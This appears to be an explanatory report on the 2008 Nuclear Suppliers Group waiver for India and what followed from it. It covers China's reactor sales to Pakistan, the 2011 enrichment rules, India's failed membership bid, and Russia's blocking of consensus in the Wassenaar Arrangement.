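The waiver left out the cut-off and other conditions that Berman had demanded, yet Congress approved the American agreement with India within a month. On 10 September Bush certified that India had filed its declaration of civilian plants with the IAEA. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said India had "not yet" done so. Congress got around this by requiring that the eventual declaration not be "materially inconsistent" with India's published plan.

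Berman agreed to a quick vote after Rice promised that an NSG ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT would be Washington's "highest priority". The House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and Bush signed it into law on 8 October, as Disarmament Diplomacy records. The NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, but Indian officials maintained that a general decision could not override their waiver, according to DNA's *Nuclear Suppliers Group can't undo waiver granted to India* (2011).

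### What the waiver lifts and what it keeps

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) wrote the waiver as an exception to numbered paragraphs of its guidelines, and the IAEA circulated it as document INFCIRC/734. The guidelines in force at the time appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007).

The waiver lifts paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) for Trigger List goods. Paragraph 4(a) is the full-scope rule, and the other two contain its exceptions for safety and for old contracts, which India no longer needed once the rule was lifted. Members may now sell these goods to India "for peaceful purposes" and for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, so India cannot lawfully place an imported reactor in its military program.

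For dual-use goods, the waiver drops two of the factors that members weigh before approving a sale: whether the buyer belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty with full safeguards, and whether it has uninspected plants. The first American draft dropped only the second, so the final text was more favorable to India on this point.

Most of the guidelines still apply to India:

- It must promise not to use imports in any nuclear explosive and must protect them against theft.
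- Members should show restraint in selling enrichment or reprocessing plants. An imported enrichment plant may not produce uranium enriched above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.
- India needs the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items.
- Members should refuse any sale that they believe would contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.
- Each government may add conditions of its own.

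Because of the last provision, the waiver allows sales but does not require them. Australia, a large uranium exporter, indicated at the time that it would keep requiring full-scope safeguards, and Japan had a similar policy.

The waiver requires the sellers, but not India, to report to the group. At each annual plenary, members must notify one another of the Trigger List exports to India they have approved. The waiver only invites them to share information about their agreements with India, and does not require them to report dual-use sales. The chair consults India, including on changes to the guidelines, then informs the members.

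### If India tests again

If India tested a weapon and New Zealand asked for consultations, the members would have to meet, because the six had made meeting compulsory. They would then follow paragraph 16 of the guidelines.

1. They would establish whether India had broken an understanding with its suppliers. The paragraph gives a nuclear explosion as a particular example of such a breach.
2. During the talks, no member should undercut measures that others might take, and each should consider suspending its Trigger List exports.
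3. They should then agree on a response, which "could include the termination of nuclear transfers".

The Nuclear Suppliers Group acts only by consensus, so Russia or France could block a joint cut-off if India tested a nuclear weapon. Each government could still stop its own sales, and American law would halt American trade unless the president intervened. On the day of the waiver, New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" after a test, and Japan said that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade".

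Since the September 2008 waiver, a single member's objection has been enough to stop the group from jointly ending nuclear trade with India, whereas before it was enough to keep that trade forbidden. France and Russia, the suppliers most likely to have reactors under contract, had signed no promise to stop selling after a nuclear test.

Indian officials and their critics drew opposite conclusions from the waiver's text. Mukherjee had told India's Parliament that the country had a "sovereign right to test" and that only its own voluntary moratorium restrained it. Kimball, who opposed the waiver, argued in a note of 6 September 2008 that it was undeniably based on India's pledges and that most suppliers would stop trading with India after a test. Lewis saw a potential "trainwreck" because India believed it had protected its fuel supply, while other governments believed they could isolate it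 again.

### The argument for bringing India in

Supporters pointed out that the full-scope rule had failed to disarm India. India had tested in 1974, before the rule existed, and again in 1998, while it was in force. By 2008 nobody expected India to give up its weapons and join the NPT. Keeping the rule would have left 16 of India's 22 thermal reactors uninspected, compared with eight under the deal.

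They also saw India as a potential supplier that the group needed on its side. In his statement, Mukherjee expressed interest in joining nuclear trade "as a supplier nation". Ashley Tellis, an adviser who promoted the deal, argued that India's good export record came from its own decisions, not from any international agreement, so its government could change its mind. Its engineers were also working on advanced fuel technology. He thought a lasting agreement with clear benefits and obligations would give India something to lose if it sold that technology. Under the joining condition, Washington was offering to reduce refusals before India had any export trade worth giving up, when its cooperation was easiest to secure.

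The realists in the administration went further. They thought the existing rules constrained law-abiding countries and did little to stop dangerous ones. They saw no sense in treating India, a democracy that could help balance China, like North Korea. Rice called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework", and Singh welcomed the end of what he called India's "isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).

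Indian politics strengthened the supporters' case. Singh had won the July confidence vote by only 19 votes, against opponents who claimed even these terms would cripple the weapons programme. A deal that required India to sign the test ban treaty might well have failed in New Delhi. Those who wanted more inspections could reasonably prefer a deal that covered 14 reactors to a better one that India would never sign.

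### The argument that it rewarded staying out

Opponents objected that the NPT's members had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection in exchange for nuclear trade, while India would get the trade without doing either. In August, experts and organizations from 24 countries appealed against the waiver, as described in the Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). They included Jayantha Dhanapala, who had presided over the 1995 conference that extended the treaty, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Opponents also questioned India's reputation for responsibility, since it had built its first nuclear device using imports meant for peaceful purposes.

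The critics' most concrete argument was that imported uranium, though restricted to inspected reactors, would free India's own uranium for weapons. For example, using invented figures, if a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its inspected power reactors need 300, only 100 tonnes remain for bombs. If it imports 300 tonnes for the reactors, it can use all 400 tonnes of its own for weapons, and inspectors would find nothing wrong because none of the imports were diverted. Kimball argued that supplying the fuel was inconsistent with the suppliers' duty under Article I of the NPT not to assist another country's weapons programme, and warned that Pakistan would respond by making more bomb material.

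The argument shows what the waiver made possible, not what India would do. But India was short of uranium, so although the old rule had not disarmed it, expanding the arsenal had meant generating less electricity. Supporters of the waiver who said that the rule had no effect on India were therefore only partly right.

The shortage also gave the suppliers leverage, and critics thought the suppliers had wasted it. Perkovich argued that smaller countries would have been less resentful if India had signed the test ban treaty and stopped making fissile material for bombs. He thought other governments would probably have pushed for stronger terms if Washington had consulted them at the start. By the time the proposal reached the NSG, it had three years of momentum. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, considered some kind of approval inevitable but blamed the weak terms on the rush to finish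 before Bush left office. Kimball was willing to let India walk away if it refused stronger terms.

Critics also feared that the exception for India would set a precedent. In July 2008, by Perkovich's account, an American asked a North Korean diplomat whether anyone had promised his country a nuclear plant before it disarmed. "You did it for India," the diplomat replied. When the American objected that the two countries were very different, the diplomat said Washington had shown it could treat a country differently whenever it wanted to. A defender of the waiver could answer that India had never joined the NPT and so had not broken it. The NSG could have drawn that distinction in 2008, but the waiver contains no general criteria from which another country could learn why India qualified and it did not.

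Some Indians opposed the waiver for the opposite reason. Brahma Chellaney, a strategic studies professor in New Delhi, argued in Rediff's *India's ever-shifting nuclear goalpost* (2008) that India had turned voluntary pledges into conditions of trade. He argued that India would have to follow the rules of a group that would not admit it, and that the members could change those rules after India had spent billions on imported reactors. India later sought membership partly to escape that position.

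### What India gave and what it got

Bano describes India as the first country that the NSG allowed to trade with its members while keeping a weapons programme. Four of India's six commitments were policies it already had or had already promised to follow. The two new commitments were the inspections and the Additional Protocol, and the Protocol would apply only to plants that India chose to classify as civilian.

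| What India gave | What India got |
|---|---|
| Inspection of eight more power reactors by 2014, bringing the total to 14 of 22 | Permission for NSG members to sell it reactors, fuel and parts for inspected civilian plants |
| A promise to sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian plants | Eight power reactors and two fast breeders outside inspection, and the right to classify future reactors itself |
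| Export controls that match the NSG's lists and guidelines, which it had pledged in 2005 | Consultation on changes to those guidelines, without a vote |
| A restated moratorium on nuclear tests | No automatic end to trade if it tests |
| A continued refusal to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology | No explicit ban on buying that technology, though members said they did not intend to sell it |
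| Continued support for a future treaty on fissile material | Freedom to go on making fissile material for weapons in the meantime |

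## What the India waiver changed and what it cost

After eighteen years, most of the predictions that supporters and opponents made about the 2008 waiver can be checked. Opponents thought that other countries would demand the same treatment and that India would find it easier to test another weapon. Squassoni expected India to exploit the differences between its suppliers, and thought the decision might make it harder to persuade India to sign the test ban treaty or stop making bomb material. Supporters promised more inspections and a large trade in reactors, and said India would have something to lose. The most serious breach of the NSG's rules since then has come from China, a member since 2004, and much of the argument about the waiver's harm is about whether it made that breach easier.

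### China's entry in 2004

China took almost a decade to join the NSG. In 1995 the United States asked it to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, an older group of suppliers that interprets the export clause of the NPT, and China joined the committee in 1997. Wolf (2004), a senior State Department official, told Congress in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* that China chose the committee because of Pakistan. China was supplying a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and Pakistan did not accept the full-scope safeguards that the NSG required but the committee did not.

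China aligned its export controls with the NSG's before it joined the group. In 1997 it issued nuclear export rules based on a list that matched the NSG's in substance, and the next year it did the same for dual-use goods. Chinese officials had told the Americans that they could not slavishly copy the NSG's dual-use list, but the entries in the list China published were the same "right down to the indentations".

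By 2002 Chinese officials were asking how the NSG treated contracts signed before a country joined. The guidelines let new members complete such contracts under what diplomats call the grandfather clause. China applied to join on 26 January 2004 and promised to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. On 18 May Wolf told the House International Relations Committee that China would also supply a second Chashma reactor, which the clause allowed. China had concluded the contract only two weeks earlier, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deals Adding Up for South Asia*. Members admitted China at their plenary in Sweden later that month.

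Wolf also did not expect China to behave like Russia, which had caused trouble in the group to protect its nuclear sales to India. He thought such supply relationships were "not an issue for China", but within five years he was proved wrong.

China's promises about Pakistan are hard to pin down because it made them in a closed meeting. People who were there told Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, that China listed the goods it still owed Pakistan under an old trade agreement and said it did not intend to sell reactors beyond the first two (Hibbs, 2011, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*). Thomas Countryman, an American official, later said that members had agreed to "grandfather construction of plants in Pakistan which China had initiated" (Rediff, 2016), which in 2004 meant two plants.

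### Five more reactors for Pakistan

For four years after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China sold Pakistan no new reactors, although Pakistan wanted two more. About six weeks after the waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, announced that China would help build them, Rediff reported. They became Chashma 3 and 4. China later sold Pakistan two larger reactors for Karachi and a third for Chashma.

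The United States accepts only the first two of these projects as consistent with China's commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026).

| Reactor | Deal | Covered by the grandfather clause, in Washington's view | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1991 | Yes | Operating |
| Chashma 2 | May 2004 | Yes | Operating |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | Announced October 2008 | No | Operating |
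| Karachi 2 and 3 | 2013 | No | Operating |
| Chashma 5 | June 2023 | No | Under construction, due in September 2030 |

Chinese officials have defended the later sales as the continuation of earlier commitments. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that Chashma 3 and 4 belonged to a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, NTI reports. Commentators at IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, point out that the underlying agreement has no end date and that China still treats it as the basis for cooperation. Wolf had described the clause as covering "the completion of agreements and contracts entered into before membership", so China's reading has some basis in the American description of the clause. But an agreement with no end date is never completed, so on that reading the full-scope rule would never apply to Chinese sales to Pakistan, and China would have had no reason to list its remaining deliveries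 in 2004.

Other members objected to each of China's sales but did not stop any of them. At the 2010 plenary in New Zealand, several governments asked China to explain itself, and Chinese officials replied only that their exports would follow the guidelines. According to Dawn, American and European delegates made statements about the sale at the 2011 meeting, and the United States wanted China to seek the group's approval. Before the Karachi sale, the United States and others told China that the sale would violate its commitments (Curtis 2013, *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules*).

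Members could do little else. The guidelines are voluntary, and Hibbs (2010) argued in *The Breach* against pushing China out of the group. China then had sixty percent of the world's reactors under construction, and its industry was looking for export markets. Outside the NSG, China would also have been freer to sell reprocessing technology. Hibbs wanted members to ask for something in exchange for the reactors, such as Pakistan's consent to negotiations on a treaty ending the production of bomb material. Pakistan continued to block those talks while China kept building the reactors.

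Pakistan is building a fifth reactor at Chashma, a $4.8 billion project whose inner dome was installed on 10 November 2026. The country's six operating reactors have a combined capacity of 3,262 megawatts and supply about 17 percent of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). The United States accepts the supply of only two of them, which have a capacity of roughly 325 megawatts each. On its reading, no NSG member should have supplied the other four, which make up about four-fifths of the total capacity. All six are under IAEA inspection, and the breach arises because Pakistan has other plants that inspectors cannot enter.

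### Did the waiver cause the sales?

Hibbs thought the waiver was the precedent that "opened the door for China". Beijing had kept to the rules since 2004 and could have blocked India's waiver. It gave way, so it could reasonably expect the Americans to return the favour. It had also told the group that it wanted the exemption to follow the principle of "non-discrimination". When Qureshi announced the new reactors, he said Beijing had spoken out against the "discriminatory nature" of the American deal with India.

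Some evidence suggests that the waiver did not prompt China's reactor sale to Pakistan. Pakistan had been asking for the reactors since 2004, and nuclear cooperation was already a prominent subject when President Hu Jintao visited in 2006, according to IDSA's *China to Supply Two Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan*. China also never cited the waiver as its legal ground. But Hu's visit came more than a year after Bush and Singh announced their plan, so the 2006 talks show only that China did not wait for the vote in Vienna, not that it would have acted without the US-India plan.

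China also had an older example to follow. In 2001, seven years before the waiver, Russia stretched the exception for safety to send 57 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur reactors. Members generally understood that exception to cover only an imminent radiological disaster. According to Viski's *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2012), they protested but could do nothing about it.

The waiver probably brought forward the deal for Chashma 3 and 4, and it certainly weakened the people who objected. It explains much less about the deals for Karachi in 2013 and Chashma 5 in 2023. By then China had a new reactor design to sell abroad, which it first exported to Karachi. It had also learned from the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 that members would complain and then let the matter drop.

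Ashley Tellis, who had promoted the India deal, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear "Deal"* (2010) that the two cases differed significantly, partly because the American terms had been open to public debate. The United States also asked 44 other governments for permission and got it, so the rule changed for one country and everyone could read the text. China's sales to Pakistan went ahead without such a request. They left the written rule unchanged but showed that a large enough member could ignore it, which is arguably worse for the group's credibility than an exception that members approved.

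### Requests for the same treatment

Pakistan wanted its own waiver and kept asking for the same trade rights as India. The Bush administration refused, and the agreement Pakistan signed in Beijing in October 2008 fell short of the broad nuclear pact that the Pakistani press had predicted. In 2007, while Washington was still preparing its proposal for India, Israeli officials gave NSG members a paper suggesting general criteria under which any country outside the NPT could trade. Members did not act on it.

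Some American and European specialists thought the NSG should now write such criteria itself. In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, Perkovich proposed in 2009 that members set conditions for Pakistan and Israel that India would also have met, so that Pakistanis could not call them unfair. To separate India from countries that had broken their commitments, Perkovich also suggested refusing nuclear cooperation to any state that:

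- violated its inspection agreements or removed material from safeguards;
- made nuclear threats against compliant countries without nuclear weapons;
- did not recognize the existence of other states;
- was complicit with terrorist organizations.

Perkovich had Iran and North Korea in mind, but Pakistan did not recognize Israel either. Read literally, the criteria would have excluded the country they were supposed to attract.

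Two years later Perkovich, Hibbs and Toby Dalton proposed a "roadmap" for countries without full-scope safeguards to qualify for civilian nuclear trade. They hoped it would bring China's sales back under the group's authority. Goldschmidt (2011), in *A Criteria-based Approach for Non-NPT States' NSG Membership*, considered who should be allowed to join the group.

No group of members has adopted criteria for nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty, partly because Pakistan could already buy reactors from China without accepting new terms. According to Pakistani officials, China also offered very generous credit. Criteria would have offered Pakistan access to other suppliers, but few were eager to sell there.

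Opponents of the waiver most feared that countries inside the treaty would follow India's example, but such imitation is harder to trace. Perkovich reported that some Iranians privately hoped the world would accept their enrichment programme as it had accepted India's weapons, because Iran too was an important country. But Iran had been enriching uranium since before the waiver, and the 2015 deal that let it continue came out of years of sanctions and negotiation. The waiver gave Iranian and North Korean diplomats a useful argument, but there is no sign that it got them better terms.

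### How treaty members and other suppliers reacted

At the time of the waiver, 146 parties to the NPT were outside the NSG and had no vote on it. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, a number of them called the India deal a dangerous precedent. Bano (2013) notes in *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* that the conference's final document nevertheless reaffirmed that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards. The governments that had waived this rule for India two years earlier also endorsed it for other countries. The Arms Control Association later argued that China's 2013 sale to Pakistan contradicted the document, according to India TV.

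The 2015 and 2022 NPT review conferences ended without an agreed text because of disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine, not the waiver. No country has left the NPT since the waiver, although Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026.

The only reported case of a treaty member holding back because of India comes from one official, who told Perkovich in May 2009 about at least one unnamed state with nuclear ambitions. It had put off adopting an Additional Protocol because its leaders were dismayed that Washington was rewarding a country that had refused the treaty. The official was speaking about the deal's announcement in 2005, and the state may have signed since.

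Suppliers changed their conduct much more than treaty members did. Canada, the first supplier to require full-scope safeguards on its own, signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2010. Australia, which had meant to keep its own requirement, agreed in 2014 to sell India uranium. Japan signed an agreement in 2016, after long domestic argument, and stated in an attached note that it could end cooperation if India departed from Mukherjee's statement of September 2008. All three could have kept stricter rules than the group's, but each relaxed them for India within eight years of the waiver.

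These agreements are a direct result of the waiver, since the NSG's rules would have forbidden the trade before September 2008. Whether they did harm depends on what one thinks the full-scope rule was for. A supporter would say that Canada and Australia simply brought their policies into line with the group's decision. But their national rules had also been a safeguard in case the group's rule weakened, and that safeguard no longer applies to India.

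### The 2011 rule on enrichment plants

The NSG did tighten one rule after the waiver. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs. Until 2011 the guidelines asked members only to "exercise restraint" in selling these plants.

The effort to replace that phrase began with India. After Russia's 2001 fuel sale to India's Tarapur plant, American officials worried that a member might stretch an exception to sell something more dangerous, and suggested tighter limits on sensitive technology. The idea became more urgent when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed, and in February 2004 Bush asked members to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants only to countries that already had working ones. Most members would not accept a permanent division between countries with and without such plants. France proposed criteria that any buyer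 could meet, and by 2008 many members supported a draft.

Members took three more years to agree on it. Brazil and Argentina had not signed Additional Protocols and objected to making one a condition. They pointed to their own joint inspection agency, which works with the IAEA. South Africa called the condition unfair because the protocol was voluntary. Turkey feared that its neighbours would count against it in a test of regional stability, and South Korea did not want to give up the technology for good.

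In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, members agreed that they should not authorize these sales unless the buyer:

- belongs to the NPT and complies with it;
- has no outstanding breach of its inspection agreements;
- carries out the export controls that the UN Security Council requires;
- promises not to use the plant for explosives or pass it on, and accepts full-scope safeguards on it;
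- protects its nuclear plants against theft and attack;
- has committed itself to international safety conventions.

The buyer must also have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA. That wording let Brazil and Argentina meet the condition. Their agency announced that the NSG had accepted their arrangement as an alternative to the protocol, although "pending" suggests a temporary substitute. Suppliers should also avoid sharing design knowledge that would let the buyer copy the plant.

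India meets neither the first condition nor the requirement for full-scope safeguards. The Indian press and opposition parties attacked the change as a reversal of the waiver, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, and members of Parliament asked whether the group had aimed it at India. The three big suppliers then reassured New Delhi. French foreign minister Alain Juppé said the new rules would not stop France from selling India this technology. The State Department said that nothing in them detracted from its "full commitment" to nuclear cooperation. Russia kept the option open, but decided to build at least one planned reprocessing plant at home instead of in India.

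The NSG has never said publicly whether the general rule of 2011 or the exception of 2008 prevails. Squassoni's forecast that India would exploit differences among suppliers fits these statements well, but not the trade so far, because no member is known to have sold India an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The 2011 revision was also the group's best evidence that it could still adapt. Long-standing members with their own disputes had caused the delay, and the waiver had, if anything, made it easier to agree on a tighter rule by showing what a loose one allowed.

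Another American proposal failed too. Wolf had said in 2004 that Washington expected China's support for making an Additional Protocol a condition of all Trigger List sales by the end of 2005, but the 2011 text applies that condition only to enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil's and Argentina's objections would have been enough to prevent a wider condition even without India's waiver.

### Uranium and reactors for India

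India's first gain was fuel. In February 2009 it agreed to buy 2,000 tonnes of uranium from Russia, and it was negotiating for another 300 tonnes a year from France. Kazakhstan also signed an agreement that provided for uranium deliveries. These purchases resulted directly from the waiver and ended the shortage that had limited the output of India's reactors.

India met its inspection commitments. By the end of 2014 it had put the promised fourteen reactors under IAEA safeguards, eight more than before the deal, and its Additional Protocol had come into force that July. At the end of 2010 it also shut down CIRUS, the research reactor behind its 1974 test, which the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists among India's commitments.

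The reactor trade has fallen well short of expectations. Viski records that Russia signed a deal in March 2010 to build sixteen reactors and France signed one that December to build two, while the agreement with the United States referred to helping India reach 25,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. India had less than 7,000 megawatts that year. The only large foreign reactors to start up after the waiver were two Russian units at Kudankulam, which Moscow had agreed to supply in 1988 and could have delivered under the old rules. Russia began building four more there between 2017 and 2021, but none was running at the end of 2025, and American and French companies had not started building any.

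Pakistan, which has no waiver, received four foreign reactors from deals made after September 2008, while India received none that depended on its waiver. China offered Pakistan finance and a builder ready to start. India passed a liability law in 2010 that let plant operators seek damages from their suppliers, and American and French firms would not sell on those terms. The Fukushima accident in 2011 and the rising cost of Western reactors would have slowed the trade in any case.

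India replaced the liability law in December 2025, limiting claims against suppliers largely to what their contracts provide and opening nuclear power to private companies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had taken three Indian nuclear organizations off its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a license for American goods. One of them, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, had been on the list since India's 1998 tests. Washington lifted this restriction of its own more than sixteen years after the NSG lifted its ban, so a supplier country's domestic rules can evidently matter as much to a buyer as the group's.

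### Tests, warheads and exports

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Opponents had warned that the waiver would make a test less damaging for India, and on paper it did, since India can now stockpile foreign fuel and use its own for the military. But the moratorium was already ten years old when the waiver passed, so its survival is weak evidence for or against the waiver. India has still not signed the test ban treaty, as Squassoni expected, though it had also refused to sign before the waiver.

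SIPRI estimated India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2008 and about 180 at the start of 2025. This growth is consistent with critics' argument that imported uranium would free India's own for bombs. But Pakistan, with no waiver and no comparable uranium imports, went from about 60 warheads to about 170 over the same years. If uranium had been the main limit on India, its arsenal should have grown faster than Pakistan's. This comparison is not a complete defence of the waiver, because Pakistan may have built faster in response to the deal. Perkovich noted that Pakistani officials saw the deal as adding to the threat from India, but also that Pakistan had planned its third plutonium reactor at Khushab before the deal.

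Pakistan cited the waiver when it blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material. Many NSG members suspected that China was behind the refusal. Pakistan also had its own motive, since the treaty would have frozen its stocks while it was trying to catch up with India. The waiver gave Pakistan a respectable reason for a position it might have taken anyway. It also removed the best chance to get India to halt production, since India had been short enough of uranium in 2008 to need a deal.

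Supporters of the 2008 waiver count India's clean nuclear export record since then as a success, but the record was clean before the waiver too. The controls India adopted in 2005 came from its bargain with Washington, and the United States eased its own controls on India in return. Viski reports that the share of American dual-use exports to India needing a license fell from 40 percent to 0.3 percent after the two countries agreed to cooperate. India's record is weaker on ordinary dual-use trade. In October 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on nineteen Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia's war industry, several of them with electronics.

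## What new members can block

The 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Membership would give India a vote and with it a veto. A member keeps its veto even if it stops cooperating, so admitting a member may hamper a group long after the benefit has ended.

A hypothetical example shows that one hostile member can matter more than several ordinary new ones. Suppose each of a group's 42 members independently has a 1 percent chance of blocking any given proposal. Then 66 percent of proposals would pass. Adding six such members would lower that to 62 percent, but if one existing member turned hostile and blocked half of all proposals, only 33 percent would pass. The risk of a member turning hostile also builds up. Over thirty years, the age the Wassenaar Arrangement reached in 2026, a member with a 3 percent chance each year of falling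 out with the rest has a 60 percent chance of doing so.

### India's and Pakistan's applications

India applied to the NSG on 12 May 2016, and Pakistan followed about a week later. Members take five published factors into account when a country applies:

- it can supply goods on the group's lists;
- it follows the group's guidelines;
- it enforces export controls that have a basis in law;
- it belongs to the NPT, to a treaty creating a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or to an equivalent agreement, and complies with it;
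- it supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The dispute was about the fourth factor. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, treated it as a fixed requirement. India's supporters replied that members only had to weigh each factor and could admit a country that fell short on one. They cited Brazil, which joined the group in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT. But Brazil already belonged to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, while India belonged to no such zone. They also cited France, which helped found the group and stayed out of the NPT until 1992. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because France had tested a weapon before 1967 and could have joined the treaty at any time without disarming.

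India could already buy reactors and fuel under the waiver, so it wanted membership mainly for other reasons. CAPSS (2026), a defence research centre in New Delhi, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced nuclear technology among India's goals.

Members discussed the applications at their plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016. On the first day, several governments objected because India was outside the NPT. Switzerland joined them, although it had assured the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, of its support only weeks earlier, according to Scroll.in. The members took no decision on India. They agreed instead to go on discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of participation by countries outside the treaty, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

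### Why China accepted the waiver but opposed membership

China objected mainly because India had not signed the NPT, and under the consensus rule its objection was enough to keep India out, as Kashmir Reader explains. Wang Qun, China's chief arms control official, told reporters in Seoul that treaty membership was essential and that China had not invented the requirement. Yet China had let the waiver through in 2008, when India had not signed the treaty either.

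Membership would have affected China differently from the waiver, because as a member India could have questioned China's reactor sales to Pakistan at every plenary and vetoed Pakistan's own application. China was also less isolated than it had been in 2008. That year, Washington called the last four doubtful governments in the middle of the night, but according to an article in The News International, the United States had little leverage in 2016 over countries such as Switzerland and Austria.

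The 2008 waiver probably weakened India's case for admission. French and Russian suppliers had wanted access to the Indian market, and their governments pushed for the waiver to open it. By 2016 they had that access, so admitting India would not have brought them any new sales. The waiver had also left India with less to gain from joining.

### A formula for countries outside the treaty

After Seoul, China proposed that members first agree on a formula for all countries outside the NPT, and then consider particular applicants. Both steps needed consensus, so China could block India at either one.

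Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group until the Seoul meeting, drafted a formula that circulated in December 2016. It set out nine commitments for applicants, including separating their civilian nuclear plants from their military ones, placing the civilian ones under IAEA inspection, bringing an Additional Protocol into force and promising not to test a nuclear weapon. Kimball objected that the formula would require nothing of India beyond its 2008 pledges.

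If India joined first, it could keep Pakistan out indefinitely. Grossi's draft therefore also proposed that a country admitted from outside the NPT should promise not to block another such country's admission. That June, India's external affairs minister, Sushma Swaraj, had said that India would not oppose any country's entry, but that members should judge each applicant on its merits.

Given Swaraj's condition, India's promise might have achieved little. India could have technically kept it while arguing that Pakistan had not met the nine commitments, or it could have let a friendly member object instead. Pakistan would have had no legal means of enforcing the promise.

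Admitting both countries on the same day would have solved this problem, but many members distrusted Pakistan because of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Pakistan would also have gained less than India. The full-scope rule applies to buyers whether or not they belong to the group, and Pakistan has no waiver, so other members still could not have sold it reactors.

Members did not adopt Grossi's formula, and later plenaries continued the discussion that had begun in Seoul. India was still not a member in 2026. That May, the delegate of Argentina, which held the chair, told the NPT's review conference that the group worked to reinforce the treaty's rule on nuclear exports (Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). A group with that purpose has difficulty with members who reject the treaty. In June, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership during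 a visit by Modi (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). A government risks little by offering such support when it expects China to object.

### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

India's case shows members using the consensus rule to keep a country out. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia has used the rule against the founders who let it in. They admitted Russia to the arrangement, CoCom's successor, when governments wanted "to remove obstacles impeding Russia's access to the global market in high technology", according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most members imposed their own controls on exports to Russia, but they still needed its consent to add anything to the shared list.

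Russia has reasons to stay in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Junusova and Reinsch write in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that Russia sees membership as a way to keep its international status, ensure that the arrangement is not directed against it and veto proposals that could harm its interests. Membership also lets Russian officials attend the meetings where other governments discuss which technologies they want to restrict.

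Wassenaar's members meet in private, so outsiders have to infer what Russia has blocked from the group's announcements and other members' later actions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on updating the lists had "progressed". The lists did change in later years. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also agreed to drop some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

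Reinsch's judgment in 2023 that Russia had made consensus "virtually impossible" was therefore too strong. The blockage is selective. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that members still made small updates in 2025, but that a Russian veto stopped several additions. The additions that members then adopted by themselves concern newer technologies:

- quantum computers;
- gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the most advanced chips;
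- equipment for making and inspecting advanced chips;
- additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

Russia and the group's own schedule both cause delay. The group holds one decision-making plenary a year, and CSIS estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years, which is slow for chips even without a veto.

Russia has also been "obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Montenegro believes it meets all the conditions for membership. No country has joined Wassenaar since India in 2017.

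### Matching controls outside the group

Members responded by writing the blocked controls into their own laws. The approach is known as "Wassenaar minus one", although Russia, the "one", is still a member. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Spain and others added items such as quantum computers or advanced chip technology to their national lists. That September the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, the three governments that matter most for chipmaking equipment, each announced or expanded controls within days of one another.

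Governments could act together without a new agreement because experts had already worked on many of the entries at Wassenaar. SIPRI says members had "proposed and discussed" the items there. Wassenaar therefore still helped prepare the controls, even though it could no longer adopt them.

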